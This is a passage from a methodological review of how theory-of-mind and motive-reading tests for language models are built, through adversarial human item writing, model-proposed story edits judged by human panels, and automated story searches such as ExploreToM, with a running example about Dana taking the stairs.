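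Wallace and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on how a live model affects what people write. Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages over 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, one wrote against the same model throughout, and one wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Checkers approved 70% of the sentences from the group without a model, 65% from the group with the fixed model and 63% from the group with the retrained one. So most rejections had nothing to do with trying to fool a model. Crowdworkers wrote many unclear sentences without one, and the live model raised the rejection rate by five to seven percentage points. But these figures include sentences that the model answered correctly, and the rejection rate may well be higher among those that fooled it.

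The fixed model was about as easy to fool at the end as at the start. The retrained model became harder to fool, and the sentences written against it became grammatically more complex. They averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 in the group without a model. The difference is small for a single sentence, but the trend towards complexity is a problem for anyone studying readings of behaviour. Hu and colleagues expect that theory-of-mind test items will also have to become more complex as they become more adversarial. A writer who can no longer fool the model with a simple story about Dana can add people, floors and days until the model can't keep track of them, which is a task-load failure.

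Successes also become slow to produce. In the reading-comprehension work by Bartolo and colleagues, only 1.86% of the questions written against a live model produced a validated error, and each error took a median of 81 minutes of writing. They tried to speed this up with a *generative annotation assistant*, a language model that proposes a question about the passage, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore. With the best version, 9.53% of questions produced a validated error, and the time per error fell to 13 minutes.

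That version suggested an answer as well as a question. It ranked its suggestions by how badly the target model did on them, whether or not they were correct. This is close to a *failure screen*, a rule that keeps only the items a model gets wrong, and it will favour broken questions for the reasons given earlier. Bartolo and colleagues expected people to find it easier to repair a broken question that confuses the model than to invent a sound one. They seem to have been right, but this approach makes the final check more important, and their validators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46).

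A fivefold difference in such rates between studies may not mean that one model is five times as hard to fool as another. In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues list a validated error rate of 33% for language inference, on 170,294 examples. That is only about a thousand more examples than in the Adversarial NLI collection, for which Nie and colleagues report 9.5%. A thousand new examples can't account for that difference, so the two rates must have been calculated differently.

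### Running the procedure on Dana

For readings of behaviour, the passage would be the opening of the Dana story without the sentence about her month of stairs. The target reading is "habit", and the writer may add one sentence. The writer would probably first try "Dana has taken the stairs every day this month", and a current model will probably answer "habit". After a few more attempts, the writer tries "'Day nineteen!' she calls to him from the stairwell door." Suppose the model answers "avoidance". It should give the same answer several more times before the writer gets credit. The writer then explains that people will take "day nineteen" as a streak she's proud of, and verifiers read the story without seeing the target reading.

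The procedure carries over well up to this point, but verification is a problem. Verifiers can find the answer to a reading-comprehension question in the passage, and even the goose item depends only on whether chanting a name implies thinking that you know it. They can't check the writer's intended reading of Dana this way, because she has no motive outside the story. The writer's idea of her is also weak evidence of how other people will understand what she does.

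Two or three verifiers are too small a sample of readers, and twenty would do much better. If an item needs at least 16 votes out of 20, a story that divides readers evenly passes 0.6% of the time, and one that 90% of people read alike passes 96% of the time. Twenty readings cost more than three, but only the items that fooled the model need them, and those will be rare.

The reference answer should come from the readers, whatever the writer intended. Say the writer intended "habit", 18 of the 20 readers answer that Dana is showing off, and the model answers "avoidance". Adversarial NLI would keep this item out of its test set because the verifiers overruled the writer. The item is still promising for this search, because most readers agree with one another and the model disagrees with them. I would also keep the writer's bonus tied to agreement among readers, which gives writers a reason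 to make the story clear.

The labels also need rewording. Claims about another person's motives are rarely "definitely correct", so with the original labels a careful verifier would answer "neither" to almost every version of the story. Asking for the most likely reading, with "can't tell" as an option, fits the question better, but verifiers could then honestly disagree more often.

Retraining the model has no obvious use here. Nie and colleagues wanted training data, but a researcher who trains a model on its misreadings of Dana can no longer use those stories to test it. Outsiders also can't retrain most commercial models. A new round could instead start whenever a developer releases a new version. The new version would answer the old items before anyone wrote more.

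In Dynabench's sentiment task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch. Writers who start from an episode that somebody witnessed may likewise drift less towards puzzles.

### Recent collections of social items

No collection from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used the full procedure, in which people write items against a live current model, for intentions or motives. Several come close in some respects.

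The closest example is ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 expert-annotated multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) designed the questions so that shortcuts would fail, for instance by changing what a character could see, but the writers apparently had no live model to beat. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, scored below 61%. Human experts scored 87% according to the text and 89% in the results table. The gap of more than 25 points probably includes some questions that models and people read differently. But the experts also missed the official answer on more than one question in ten, and the averages don't show which questions those were or whether the models missed the same ones.

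Other projects use models differently. *MoMentS* (2025) has 2,335 human-annotated questions about people in films, and the annotators used a language model to make the wrong options more tempting. *OmniToM* (2026) takes its stories from an existing benchmark and uses models to label the characters' beliefs, with people validating the method on a subset. The questions in *SocialReasonBench* (2026) come from a team of AI agents working on a narrative video game, and checkers can consult the game's record of its own state. *SocialReasonBench* lists fully human-written subsets as a possible future addition.

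SimpleBench has the same aim as the live procedure. Its makers wanted questions that were fairly easy for people but still hard for the models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. The questions cover space, time and trick wording as well as social situations. Nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on an early version, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9%. With so few participants, one person scoring 17 points lower would have closed the remaining gap.

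## Small edits to a story, proposed by models and judged by people

A person writing items to fool a live model may need more than an hour for each confirmed error. It's much quicker to have a language model propose small changes to an existing story and ask people only to read and answer. Unlike a single surprising item, a pair of nearly identical stories also shows which fact changed the answer.

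### From one story to two

In one version of the Dana story, she has taken the stairs every day this month. A *generator*, the model that writes the edits, receives this version with an instruction to change one fact, and returns "Dana has taken the lift every day this month." The edit removes readers' reason to answer "habit", and many will probably switch to "avoidance".

The instruction should specify what stays fixed. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests whether models explain their answers faithfully, has a useful template that gives the generator a list of the facts in a question, marks which to keep and which to change, and ends with a check for contradictions in the result. That check would catch some edits like the locked staircase.

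Models asked for a small edit still sometimes change too much. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini edited papers so that their reasoning no longer held, and annotators assessed 92 of its edits. They judged 91.3% plausible and 79.4% minimal, so about one edit in five changed more than necessary. A current model editing a four-sentence story should do better, but someone still has to compare the versions.

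The target model then reads each version several times, each time in a fresh conversation and with the question in the same form, because the form can change the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked models who was at fault in everyday conflicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of the verdicts on identical texts.

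Finally, two groups of people each read a different version of the story, because anyone who reads both will notice that the stairs became the lift and may conclude that the change is supposed to matter. Neither group should know what the model answered.

### Who changes their reading

An edit can change how people read the behaviour, how the model reads it, both or neither. The outcomes in this table are invented. Each edit is made to the story with the month of stairs, where everyone reads the behaviour as habit.

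| | Model keeps its reading | Model changes its reading |
|---|---|---|
| People keep theirs | "Lobby" becomes "entrance hall". Everyone still answers "habit". | "Sees Tom" becomes "spots Tom". People still answer "habit", but the model switches to "avoidance". |
| People change theirs | "Stairs every day this month" becomes "lift every day this month". People switch to "avoidance", but the model still answers "habit". | "Every day this month" becomes "every day since she and Tom quarrelled". Everyone switches to "avoidance". |

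If an edit changes only the model's reading or only people's reading, the model must differ from people on at least one of the two versions, because one unchanged reading can't match two different ones. The other two cells, where both readings change or neither does, are less informative. A model that answers "avoidance" for both versions while people answer "habit" for both lands in the top left cell, although it disagrees with people each time. The analysis therefore has to compare the answers as well as whether they changed.

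Edits that change only the model's answer are easier to find than edits that change only people's answers. A program can run thousands of edits through the model and pass on those that change its answer. It can't identify edits that change only people's answers this way, because the model's answer also stays the same after almost every edit that doesn't change people's answers. People would have to read many irrelevant edits to find the useful ones. Another model could predict people's answers, but its accuracy would depend on how well it understands people.

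Showing that an edit hasn't changed how people read the story, however, takes more readers. Suppose 80% of readers answer "habit" in both groups. With 20 readers per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points, so a sizeable shift could go unnoticed. With 200 per group, it is about 8 points.

One edit can produce both kinds of mismatch. In the whistleblowing study by Wu and Dreher, the two versions of the story differed only in whether the physician kept quiet or reported the fraud. Among 125 people, split between the versions, reporting left the average rating of his wish to help others almost unchanged (−0.01 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 0.48). In the five models, it raised that rating by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Reporting also raised people's ratings of his hostility by 0.66 points, while the changes in the models' ratings ranged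 from −0.38 to +0.49. Comparing changes largely cancels out a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. But the human average could stay the same even if the edit would have raised some readers' ratings and lowered others'.

### Cats, rats and rightfully convicted prisoners

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports the clearest published test of whether small rewordings change people's and models' judgements in the same way. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from earlier research and wrote the edits themselves, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. For example, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original does it "to shave him" in the reworded version. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded set, scoring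 how ethical each act was from −4 to +4. Four models rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
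| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The shifts are better evidence than the correlations. People rated every original act as clearly good or clearly bad, so sorting the 30 acts into those two groups is enough to give a correlation of .99 with the human averages. The models' high correlations on the original acts therefore show only that they could tell good acts from bad ones. Many of the reworded acts fall near the middle of the scale, so a high correlation on those requires much more than telling good from bad.

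In one pair, a person sets traps to kill stray cats, and the edit changes the cats to rats. The average human rating rose from −2.78 to +1.24. GPT-4o-mini's rating also rose, from −3.96 to −1.59, but still indicated disapproval. In another pair, a campaign to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to release "rightfully" convicted prisoners. The average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

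People disagreed with one another about the new versions, which makes these items less convincing as genuine splits between people and models than they look. The spread of human ratings grew on 28 of the 30 items. On eight reworded items, the human average and GPT-4o-mini's were on opposite sides of neutral, but all eight human averages were within 1.4 points of neutral, with standard deviations above 2. The prisoner item had the widest spread of all. Some readers may have missed the changed word themselves, which is a risk with any edit that keeps the sentence looking familiar. Others had to decide how ethical it is to close a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", a question with no obvious sensible answer.

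The experiment shows that these four models responded too little to changes of meaning. It doesn't provide a list of acts that people agree on and models misjudge. The models are old or small, and a current one would probably respond to the word "rightfully". The ratings measure how ethical an act is, so they apply to readings of motive only by analogy.

### Inferring a goal from a route

In an earlier experiment, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) asked participants directly about a character's goal. The scenarios in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* describe a game show in which Alice heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy, some of them behind locked doors. Participants read what she did and rated how likely each trophy was to be her goal. The 18 scenarios came in four variants. In the first, any key opened any door; in the second, a key opened only doors of its own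 colour; in the third, a key opened only doors of a different colour. The fourth had no doors and gave distances instead.

Ying and colleagues compared the ratings with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a program that does *inverse planning*, which means working backwards from actions to the goal that would make them sensible:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first factor is higher for trophies that take less effort to reach. The second is high if each step lies on an efficient route to the goal. More exactly, the program gives each possible step a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is minus the effort needed to reach the goal starting with that step, and β sets how consistently the person chooses efficient steps.

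In one scenario, gold is 2 steps east of Alice, silver is 3 steps south and bronze is 5 steps south. Before she moves, the goals have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, so bronze ranks last. She then walks 4 steps south, passing silver, which she would not do if she wanted gold or silver. The program and the participants both concluded that she wanted bronze, but both language models favoured silver.

Across all scenarios, the correlation with people was .93 for the program, .66 for GPT-4 and .10 for GPT-3.5. Reversing the key rule caused the largest drop. Under the "different colour" rule, a red key no longer suggests that Alice wants the trophy behind the red door. People took this into account, but GPT-4's correlation with them fell to about zero and GPT-3.5's became negative. These scores are out of date, since the GPT-4 version is from March 2023. GPT-4's overall correlation also had a wide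 interval, from .40 to .79, because there were so few scenarios.

The design has stayed more useful than the scores. The planning program shows why people should change their reading when the rule changes, so the result doesn't depend on a panel's unexplained preference. A similar program for Dana would need values for how much she dislikes stairs and how much she dislikes Tom, and the story gives neither.

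### Stories assembled from parts

Researchers can build pairs of stories that differ in one sentence by construction, instead of asking a generator to leave everything else unchanged. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, did this for BigToM, a set of 5,000 theory-of-mind items. They wrote a causal template with slots for what a character wants, sees and believes, an event that changes the situation, and what the character does next. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, and a program combined the sentences into stories. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. In the next sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

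GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, each of which gave 25 versions. Gandhi and colleagues scored the versions in pairs, so a model got credit only if it was right both when Noor misses the swap and when she sees it. A model that always answers "oat milk" would get half the items right but no complete pair.

To check quality, 200 people rated how clear and coherent the stories were, with 20 ratings per item. BigToM scored much higher than an older crowd-written set and slightly higher than items by researchers. Ullman's alterations were rated lowest among the researchers' items. But people rated only stories that state what the character saw. The versions closest to reading behaviour omit this and describe what she did next, so the reader has to infer what she believed. In a separate test of these versions with 20 people, only 82% gave the official answer when the character knew about the change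 and 72% when she didn't. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether she had noticed. GPT-4 scored 62% and 77% respectively, and answered both versions correctly for 40% of the stories.

They estimate that about 3% of the stories contain common-sense errors. One of their examples shows how an error can arise when a program joins sentences that each make sense on their own. A neighbour replaces the parcel on Azola's doorstep with one containing a scarf, and Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book". According to the answer key, she believes that the package contains a scarf, but many careful readers would answer that it contains the book.

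In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to intentions. In one of their stories, an architect renovates a park and residents lose it for a while. The edits changed whether this loss was a means to the improvement or a side effect, and whether the loss would have happened anyway. GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to request them separately and supervise this stage.

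A hundred people then judged whether the character had intended the harm. They saw more intention when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, but both effects were weak. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers filled in facts the story had left out, for example that someone else would have renovated the park. An edit can make the intended change to a story and still have little effect on readers' judgments, so a model that ignores it isn't behaving unusually. The models also often declined to take a position on intention or chose the lowest rating, which looks the same in the data as not responding to the edit.

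### Model-written social items since 2025

Recent studies have scaled up the editing far more than the human judging. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all preserved the conflict. Of those posts, 94% passed every check. Four other models then gave verdicts.

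Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but the models changed their verdicts 8.3% of the time even on unchanged posts. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well above that baseline. Flips were more common on posts where a model's answers had already varied, so many of them probably reflect close calls.

But nobody asked people to judge the edited posts, so we don't know whether their judgments would have changed too. A reader might reasonably treat a confession differently from a stranger's report of the same events. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea. The edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong. Three of the four models then switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, and some people would also find him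 less sympathetic after that change.

*DRInQ* (2026) compares models with people. It uses GPT-4o to vary the situation around a fixed remark, then asks what the speaker meant. People averaged 89%, while most of the twelve models scored around 60%. A recurring error among the models was choosing a harsher meaning than people did. In one case, people took the remark as an offer of help, while the model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In the whistleblowing study the models were too charitable, so a search for disagreements has to cover both harsher and more charitable readings.

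*SocialReasonBench* asks about alternative outcomes in its videos, and GPT-4o answered 50% of those questions correctly, compared with 88% for people. This differs from changing the video and asking for a new reading. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer. Its simulated people describe somebody's behaviour to an assistant, and one sentence in their instructions slants the account towards the opposite of the true motive. Human checkers found that more than 88% of opening messages contained the information needed for a correct answer.

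None of these studies applies the whole procedure to the motives of a character like Dana, with a model proposing edits and separate groups of people reading the two versions.

When an edit changes people's answers but not a model's, the model isn't necessarily wrong. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a false-belief task whose versions differ in what the reader knows about an object's true location. Birch and Bloom found in 2007 that this knowledge can bias adults' predictions of where a mistaken character will look. GPT-5 avoided this human bias, putting almost 100% on the place that fitted the character's belief in every version.

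### Edits that no model proposes

If the generator and the target model misunderstand people in the same way, the generator may never suggest the edit that would reveal the misunderstanding. The usual precaution is to use different models for the two jobs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini out of the models they tested, and *SocialReasonBench* flags systems from the same family as the agents that generate its material.

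Gandhi and colleagues tested directly whether a model has an unfair advantage on items it wrote, by having Claude 2 write a second set of 750. GPT-4 scored 86% on both sets. Claude 2 scored 68% on its own items and 71% on GPT-4's, so writing the items hadn't helped it. In *DRInQ*, several models likewise beat GPT-4o on items that GPT-4o had generated. This is good evidence that a model can write a question it can't answer, but accuracy on existing items doesn't show which items the models didn't write.

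Having people write a small set of edits could measure what share of the important ones the generators miss. Suppose people write 50 edits to the Dana story, and ten of them change how a panel reads her. If the generators had proposed only four of those ten, they are probably missing more than half of the edits that change how people read her.

### Cues that nobody intended

A fluent edit can imply something its writer didn't intend. In the table above, "spots Tom" was meant to match "sees Tom", but it could suggest that Dana was looking for him. Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found a similar effect in a false-belief task. Both people and 41 open language models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the text said what a character "thinks" than when it said where he "looks". The effect in people was no larger than is typical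 for the models, so the risk is that an edit changes the answers of both people and models for a reason the researcher hadn't considered.

Expert checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), two experts reviewed 30 moral stories with added material and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant to the dilemma. But an irrelevant sentence can still affect how people see a character, and a more extensive rewrite can make a clear story ambiguous.

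A better safeguard is to write the same change in several ways. "Dana has taken the lift every day this month" could also be "Dana normally takes the lift" or "This is the first time Dana has used the stairs." If people switch to "avoidance" each time and the model never does, the wording of one sentence can't explain the difference. The source story should also be unfamiliar, because a model that recognises the original may answer based on it instead of the edited version. De Haan and colleagues found models noting in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test.

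### Whose reading counts

Ying and colleagues excluded six participants because their top choices rarely matched the consensus. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people who interpret Alice's behaviour differently, which makes people appear to agree more than they do. Checking attention with questions unrelated to her goal would avoid this.

The choice of panel can matter as much as the edit. The whistleblowing study reused answers from two human samples. One came from a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, with an average age of 34, and the other from an online panel with an average age of 49. People in the second sample attributed 0.34 points less duty to the physician on the six-point scale, but they had also read a slightly different introduction, so the cause is unclear. When Wu and Dreher gave the models both introductions, along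 with matching profiles of the people to imitate, the difference was at most 0.07 points.

The readers who matter in Dana's case might be her colleagues, who know how slow the lift is and how people in that office treat one another. Even if an online panel agreed almost unanimously that she is avoiding Tom, it could be a poor guide to what her colleagues would think.

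## Automated search where the right reading is known in advance

A panel takes time to recruit, and the choice of panel can change the answer. Some searches don't need one because they use only questions whose answers follow from the story, such as where Sally will look for her sandwich. A program can work out these answers, so it can write thousands of stories, test a model on each, and keep altering them to make the model fail.

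### A story as a list of actions

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a search of this kind, called ExploreToM. Its stories are lists of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something privately. Each action is a function that takes the current state of the story and returns a new one. The state contains the facts, what each character believes about them, and what each character believes the others believe.

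When Beth leaves the kitchen, the program changes her location. Everyone in the kitchen now believes that she has left and that the others there know it too. Anyone elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen. Actions also have preconditions, which rule out contradictions like Dana's locked staircase. For example, Beth can't leave a room she isn't in. Two modifiers make the situation less symmetrical, one by adding somebody who secretly watches an action and the other by letting somebody in the room miss it.

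One of the published stories is about a prototype in a study:

| Action | Prototype is in | David believes | Sarah believes | Mark believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David and Sarah enter, and Sarah moves the prototype to the cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | – |
| David leaves | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | – |
| Mark enters | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | – |
| Mark moves the prototype to the chest | chest | cabinet | chest | chest |

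The program writes its questions and answers from the last row, without help from a language model. When asked where each person would search, GPT-4o correctly said the cabinet for David and the chest for Mark, but wrongly said the cabinet for Sarah, who had never left the room. In the usual false-belief story, the person who put the object away misses the move, so GPT-4o may have followed that pattern.

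### Choosing which story to extend

ExploreToM adds three actions at a time. To decide which unfinished story to extend next, it uses A*, a standard method for finding cheap paths, and picks the story with the lowest cost:

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *f* is a cost, unlike the *f* in the earlier formula for bad items. The first term, *g*(*s*), is the target model's accuracy on the questions about story *s*, so a story gets cheaper as the model gets more of them wrong. The second term reflects conditions set by the user, for example that the finished story should have exactly three people and two moves:

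*h*(*s*) = α × (1 − share of continuations that meet the conditions)

The program estimates this share by trying 50 random continuations. Sclar and colleagues set α to 0.1.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the three questions above gives the prototype story a *g* of 0.67. If 40 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions, *h* is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02, and *g* + *h* is 0.69. Another story with an accuracy of 0.60 but no suitable continuation would total 0.70, so the program would extend the prototype story first. Since *h* can't exceed 0.1, the program always extends a story before another if the model's accuracy on it is more than 10 percentage points lower, even if none of its continuations meet the conditions.

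A* is normally guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path if *h* never overestimates the remaining cost. The guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires costs to add up along the path, and a new action can make a story either harder or easier. The program also evaluates only 50 unfinished stories for each story it generates. The search is a reasonable way to find hard stories, but it may miss the hardest ones.

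A* search produced only slightly harder stories than a simpler method. Sclar and colleagues also generated stories without A* and kept the hardest, using the same budget of 2,500 accuracy evaluations. Llama 3.1 70B scored 2 points lower on the stories from A*. Those stories were 1.6 actions shorter on average, which is an advantage if you don't want length to cause the failures.

### Record lows and newer scores

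For the headline results, which date from December 2024, Sclar and colleagues tried nine sets of allowed actions, each with and without secret watchers and distracted characters, and generated 90 stories for each combination. GPT-4o's accuracy was 9% on its worst combination and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0%, though both models reached at least 75% on their best. These accuracies are for the type of question that the search had tried to make the models fail, so the optimiser's curse probably makes them too low.

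Scores were much higher on a broader test of 1,000 question-and-story pairs, which included questions about nested beliefs that the search hadn't targeted. GPT-4o got 61% right on stories built against it, 68% on those built against Llama and 74% on those built against Mixtral, a weaker model. Most of the difficulty therefore carried over from one model to another.

Human answers agreed with the program's 99% of the time on 100 questions about 12 of the generated stories. The search had already selected these stories, so the high agreement means that selection had not filled the set with wrong answers. Agreement fell to 89% on another 100 questions, about 12 stories that Llama had rewritten as natural prose. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the rewriting introduced ambiguity, and they use the rewritten stories only for training.

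That drop matters for anyone who wants more natural stories. Models averaged 61% accuracy on the rewritten stories. If a model with that score failed all of the disputed 11%, those questions would account for 28% of its errors. For a model that got 89% right, they could account for every error. Even the bare stories could be a problem when testing a very strong model. If it failed 2% of the questions, a 1% error rate in the answers could account for half of its failures.

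Later studies used fixed sets of ExploreToM questions instead of running a new search. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 67% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek-V3 on the bare stories. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 61%, close enough to raise doubts about what the questions measure. Many ExploreToM questions have yes-or-no answers, and Lu and colleagues found those answers so unbalanced that they left such questions out of their training data.

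They then trained the tiny model on 3,200 examples, 1,200 of them from ExploreToM, and its score rose to 90% to 93%, depending on the training method. With reinforcement learning, the smaller models also wrote much less reasoning as they improved. One shortened its answers by 88% on a related test while its accuracy nearly doubled. The stories evidently contain regularities that a small model can learn without working through the characters' beliefs step by step. The tiny model scored only 70% to 73% on stories rewritten as prose.

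The newest ExploreToM scores are in *CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). With its extended reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-122B got 70% when it answered directly and about 77% when it wrote out its reasoning several times and took the most common answer. The older Llama 3.3 70B did about as well, at 71% and 77%. These are open models of moderate size, so we can't tell from their scores how the strongest current models would do.

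Results on similar tests suggest that newer models would do much better, but on one such test, Hi-ToM, most of the improvement seems to have come from extra help rather than from the newer model. Hi-ToM is another set of program-written stories, with beliefs nested up to four deep. In *Who Knows What* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 95.5% on it with a method designed to track what each character knows, and GPT-4o scored 95.0% with the same method. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, which used different prompts, GPT-4o scored 69% on its own.

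### Mistakes about facts

GPT-4o did so well with help in keeping track that its failures in ExploreToM may have had little to do with understanding beliefs. Sclar and colleagues checked this by dividing the questions into two groups. In the first, the answer depends on which character the question is about, as when David and Sarah would look for the prototype in different places. In the second, every character would give the same answer, so knowing the facts is enough.

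| Model | Correct when beliefs differ | Correct when only facts matter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 26% |

The questions about facts were harder for all three models and made up slightly more than half of the total, so they account for about 63% of GPT-4o's errors. By the definitions used here, most of what the search found was therefore task-load failure.

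This is even clearer in the record lows. GPT-4o scored 9% in its worst combination, where its accuracy was 58% on questions involving differing beliefs and 9% on questions where only facts mattered. Llama scored 0% in its own worst combination, where the figures were 31% and 1%. These breakdowns don't average to the headline scores. A quarter of the questions in GPT-4o's worst combination involved differing beliefs, and getting 58% of those right would alone put its average above 9%. The headline scores must cover different questions or weight them differently. Even so, the paper's most quoted numbers closely match the models' accuracy on the factual questions, so they are poor evidence that the models misunderstood other minds.

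Some of the remaining errors may also come from losing track of the facts, because a model has to follow the prototype and the people before it can work out what Sarah believes. Sclar and colleagues treat fact tracking as a simpler part of theory of mind and a likely prerequisite for the rest. That is reasonable if the aim is to improve models, but it doesn't help much in finding genuine differences in how models and people read behaviour.

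### Tests that demand more than they mean to

Hu and colleagues anticipated this problem. They expect adversarial items to grow more complex, and they argue that a more complex test also measures whether a model can handle a long text, many characters, unfamiliar words or the physics of transparent bags. They call these *auxiliary demands*. Developmental psychologists have had the same argument about young children, some of whom fail the standard false-belief tasks but show some understanding of other minds in simpler versions.

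A search makes this worse because it doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. If extra moves confuse the model and the score counts only wrong answers, the program will add them. ExploreToM's stories did generally get harder, or stay about as hard, as the number of actions grew.

Hu and colleagues accept hard tests for some purposes. A company about to release a system that could harm its users needs to know if the system fails in a complicated situation, whatever the reason. For a scientific claim about theory of mind, they recommend naming the auxiliary demands, adding control conditions that test whether the model can meet them, and measuring how people do instead of assuming they would get everything right.

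There are several ways to build such controls:

- *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) pairs belief questions with questions that only require tracking the world. It also repeats the tracking questions with inanimate objects in place of people.
- Ackerman replaced the story in the text game with a list of what each player knew, leaving the rules and choices unchanged. In a second control, the story stayed and the model answered one-word questions about who knew what. Together the controls suggested that models without written reasoning could choose a sensible move but were poor at keeping track of knowledge in a form they could use.
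- *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) adds verified tracking of the story's state. On 600 questions about people's beliefs and goals in long sequences of household actions, GPT-4o scored 77.4% without the verification step and 88.3% with it, close to human accuracy.

The household result matters most here because it involves inferring people's goals from their actions. Much of the model's apparent failure to understand those people disappeared once it had a reliable record of events.

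ExploreToM already has the questions it would need for a control, since every story can come with questions about facts. The search could use them with a different cost:

*g*(*s*) = accuracy on belief questions + (1 − accuracy on fact questions)

This drawback is smallest when the model gets all the facts right but all the characters' beliefs wrong. GPT-4o's mistake about Sarah would be much more interesting if the model also correctly reported that she was still in the room and that Mark had moved the prototype to the chest. Nobody seems to have run the search this way.

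### In the room but asleep

Even a perfect program gives the right answer only under its own assumptions. Its answer is that Sarah will look in the chest, which assumes that anyone in a room notices what happens there unless the story says otherwise. Most readers would probably accept that assumption when the room is a small study, but Sarah could have been reading and not noticed. Similar uncertainty also led readers of the BigToM stories to disagree.

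Zheng and colleagues studied what a model learns from stories with fixed assumptions like these. They had a model write short rules for reasoning about other people and kept those that raised accuracy on ExploreToM questions. They then had two other models translate each rule into code, which they ran on 6,000 small simulated worlds. They counted a rule as invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer in any situation within the rule's stated scope.

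Of the 330 rules with a clear verdict, 286 were invalid. Under one rule that passed the accuracy test, a person who was present when something happened can be assumed to know about it. This rule fails if the person was asleep. No ExploreToM story has a sleeping character, so testing on those stories could not have exposed the problem. Another 115 invalid rules failed only in situations missing from the training stories, such as sleeping or lying.

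A search has the same limitation. A* only rearranges the allowed actions, and it will never produce a story in which Sarah sleeps through Mark's visit, because nobody wrote that action. So if a model treats everyone in a room as knowing everything that happens there, ExploreToM will mostly mark it correct.

The systems Zheng and colleagues tested did worst on items that require inferring a belief from an action, which are also the items closest to reading behaviour. In pairs of BigToM stories where the character sees a change in one version but not the other, the systems got both versions right only 37% of the time. GPT-4 scored 40% in 2023. But if people's earlier accuracies on the two versions, 82% and 72%, were independent, people would get both right about 59% of the time. So the gap between models and people is much smaller than the 37% score suggests.

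### Rewarding difficulty without testing the model

Testing a large model on every unfinished story is slow, so *OSCTOM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) uses small models to estimate how hard a story is. Its system, OSCToM, looks for stories in which one character's belief conflicts with the belief they attribute to somebody else. The prototype story would qualify if, at the end, Sarah realises that David still thinks the prototype is in the cabinet.

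The system adds actions such as lying about an object's location, watching through a one-way mirror and tricking one person into passing a lie to another. A reinforcement-learning program picks a sequence of these actions, receives a reward for the result, and learns over many attempts which choices tend to lead to higher rewards.

Six small language models supply the reward. Srishty and colleagues trained them on 10,000 stories that Llama 3.3 70B had annotated. One checks whether the story contains a false belief at all, and the system rejects stories that don't. The other five give scores from 0 to 1:

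*R* = 0.40 × conflict + 0.30 × depth + 0.15 × deception + 0.075 × social complexity + 0.075 × temporal complexity

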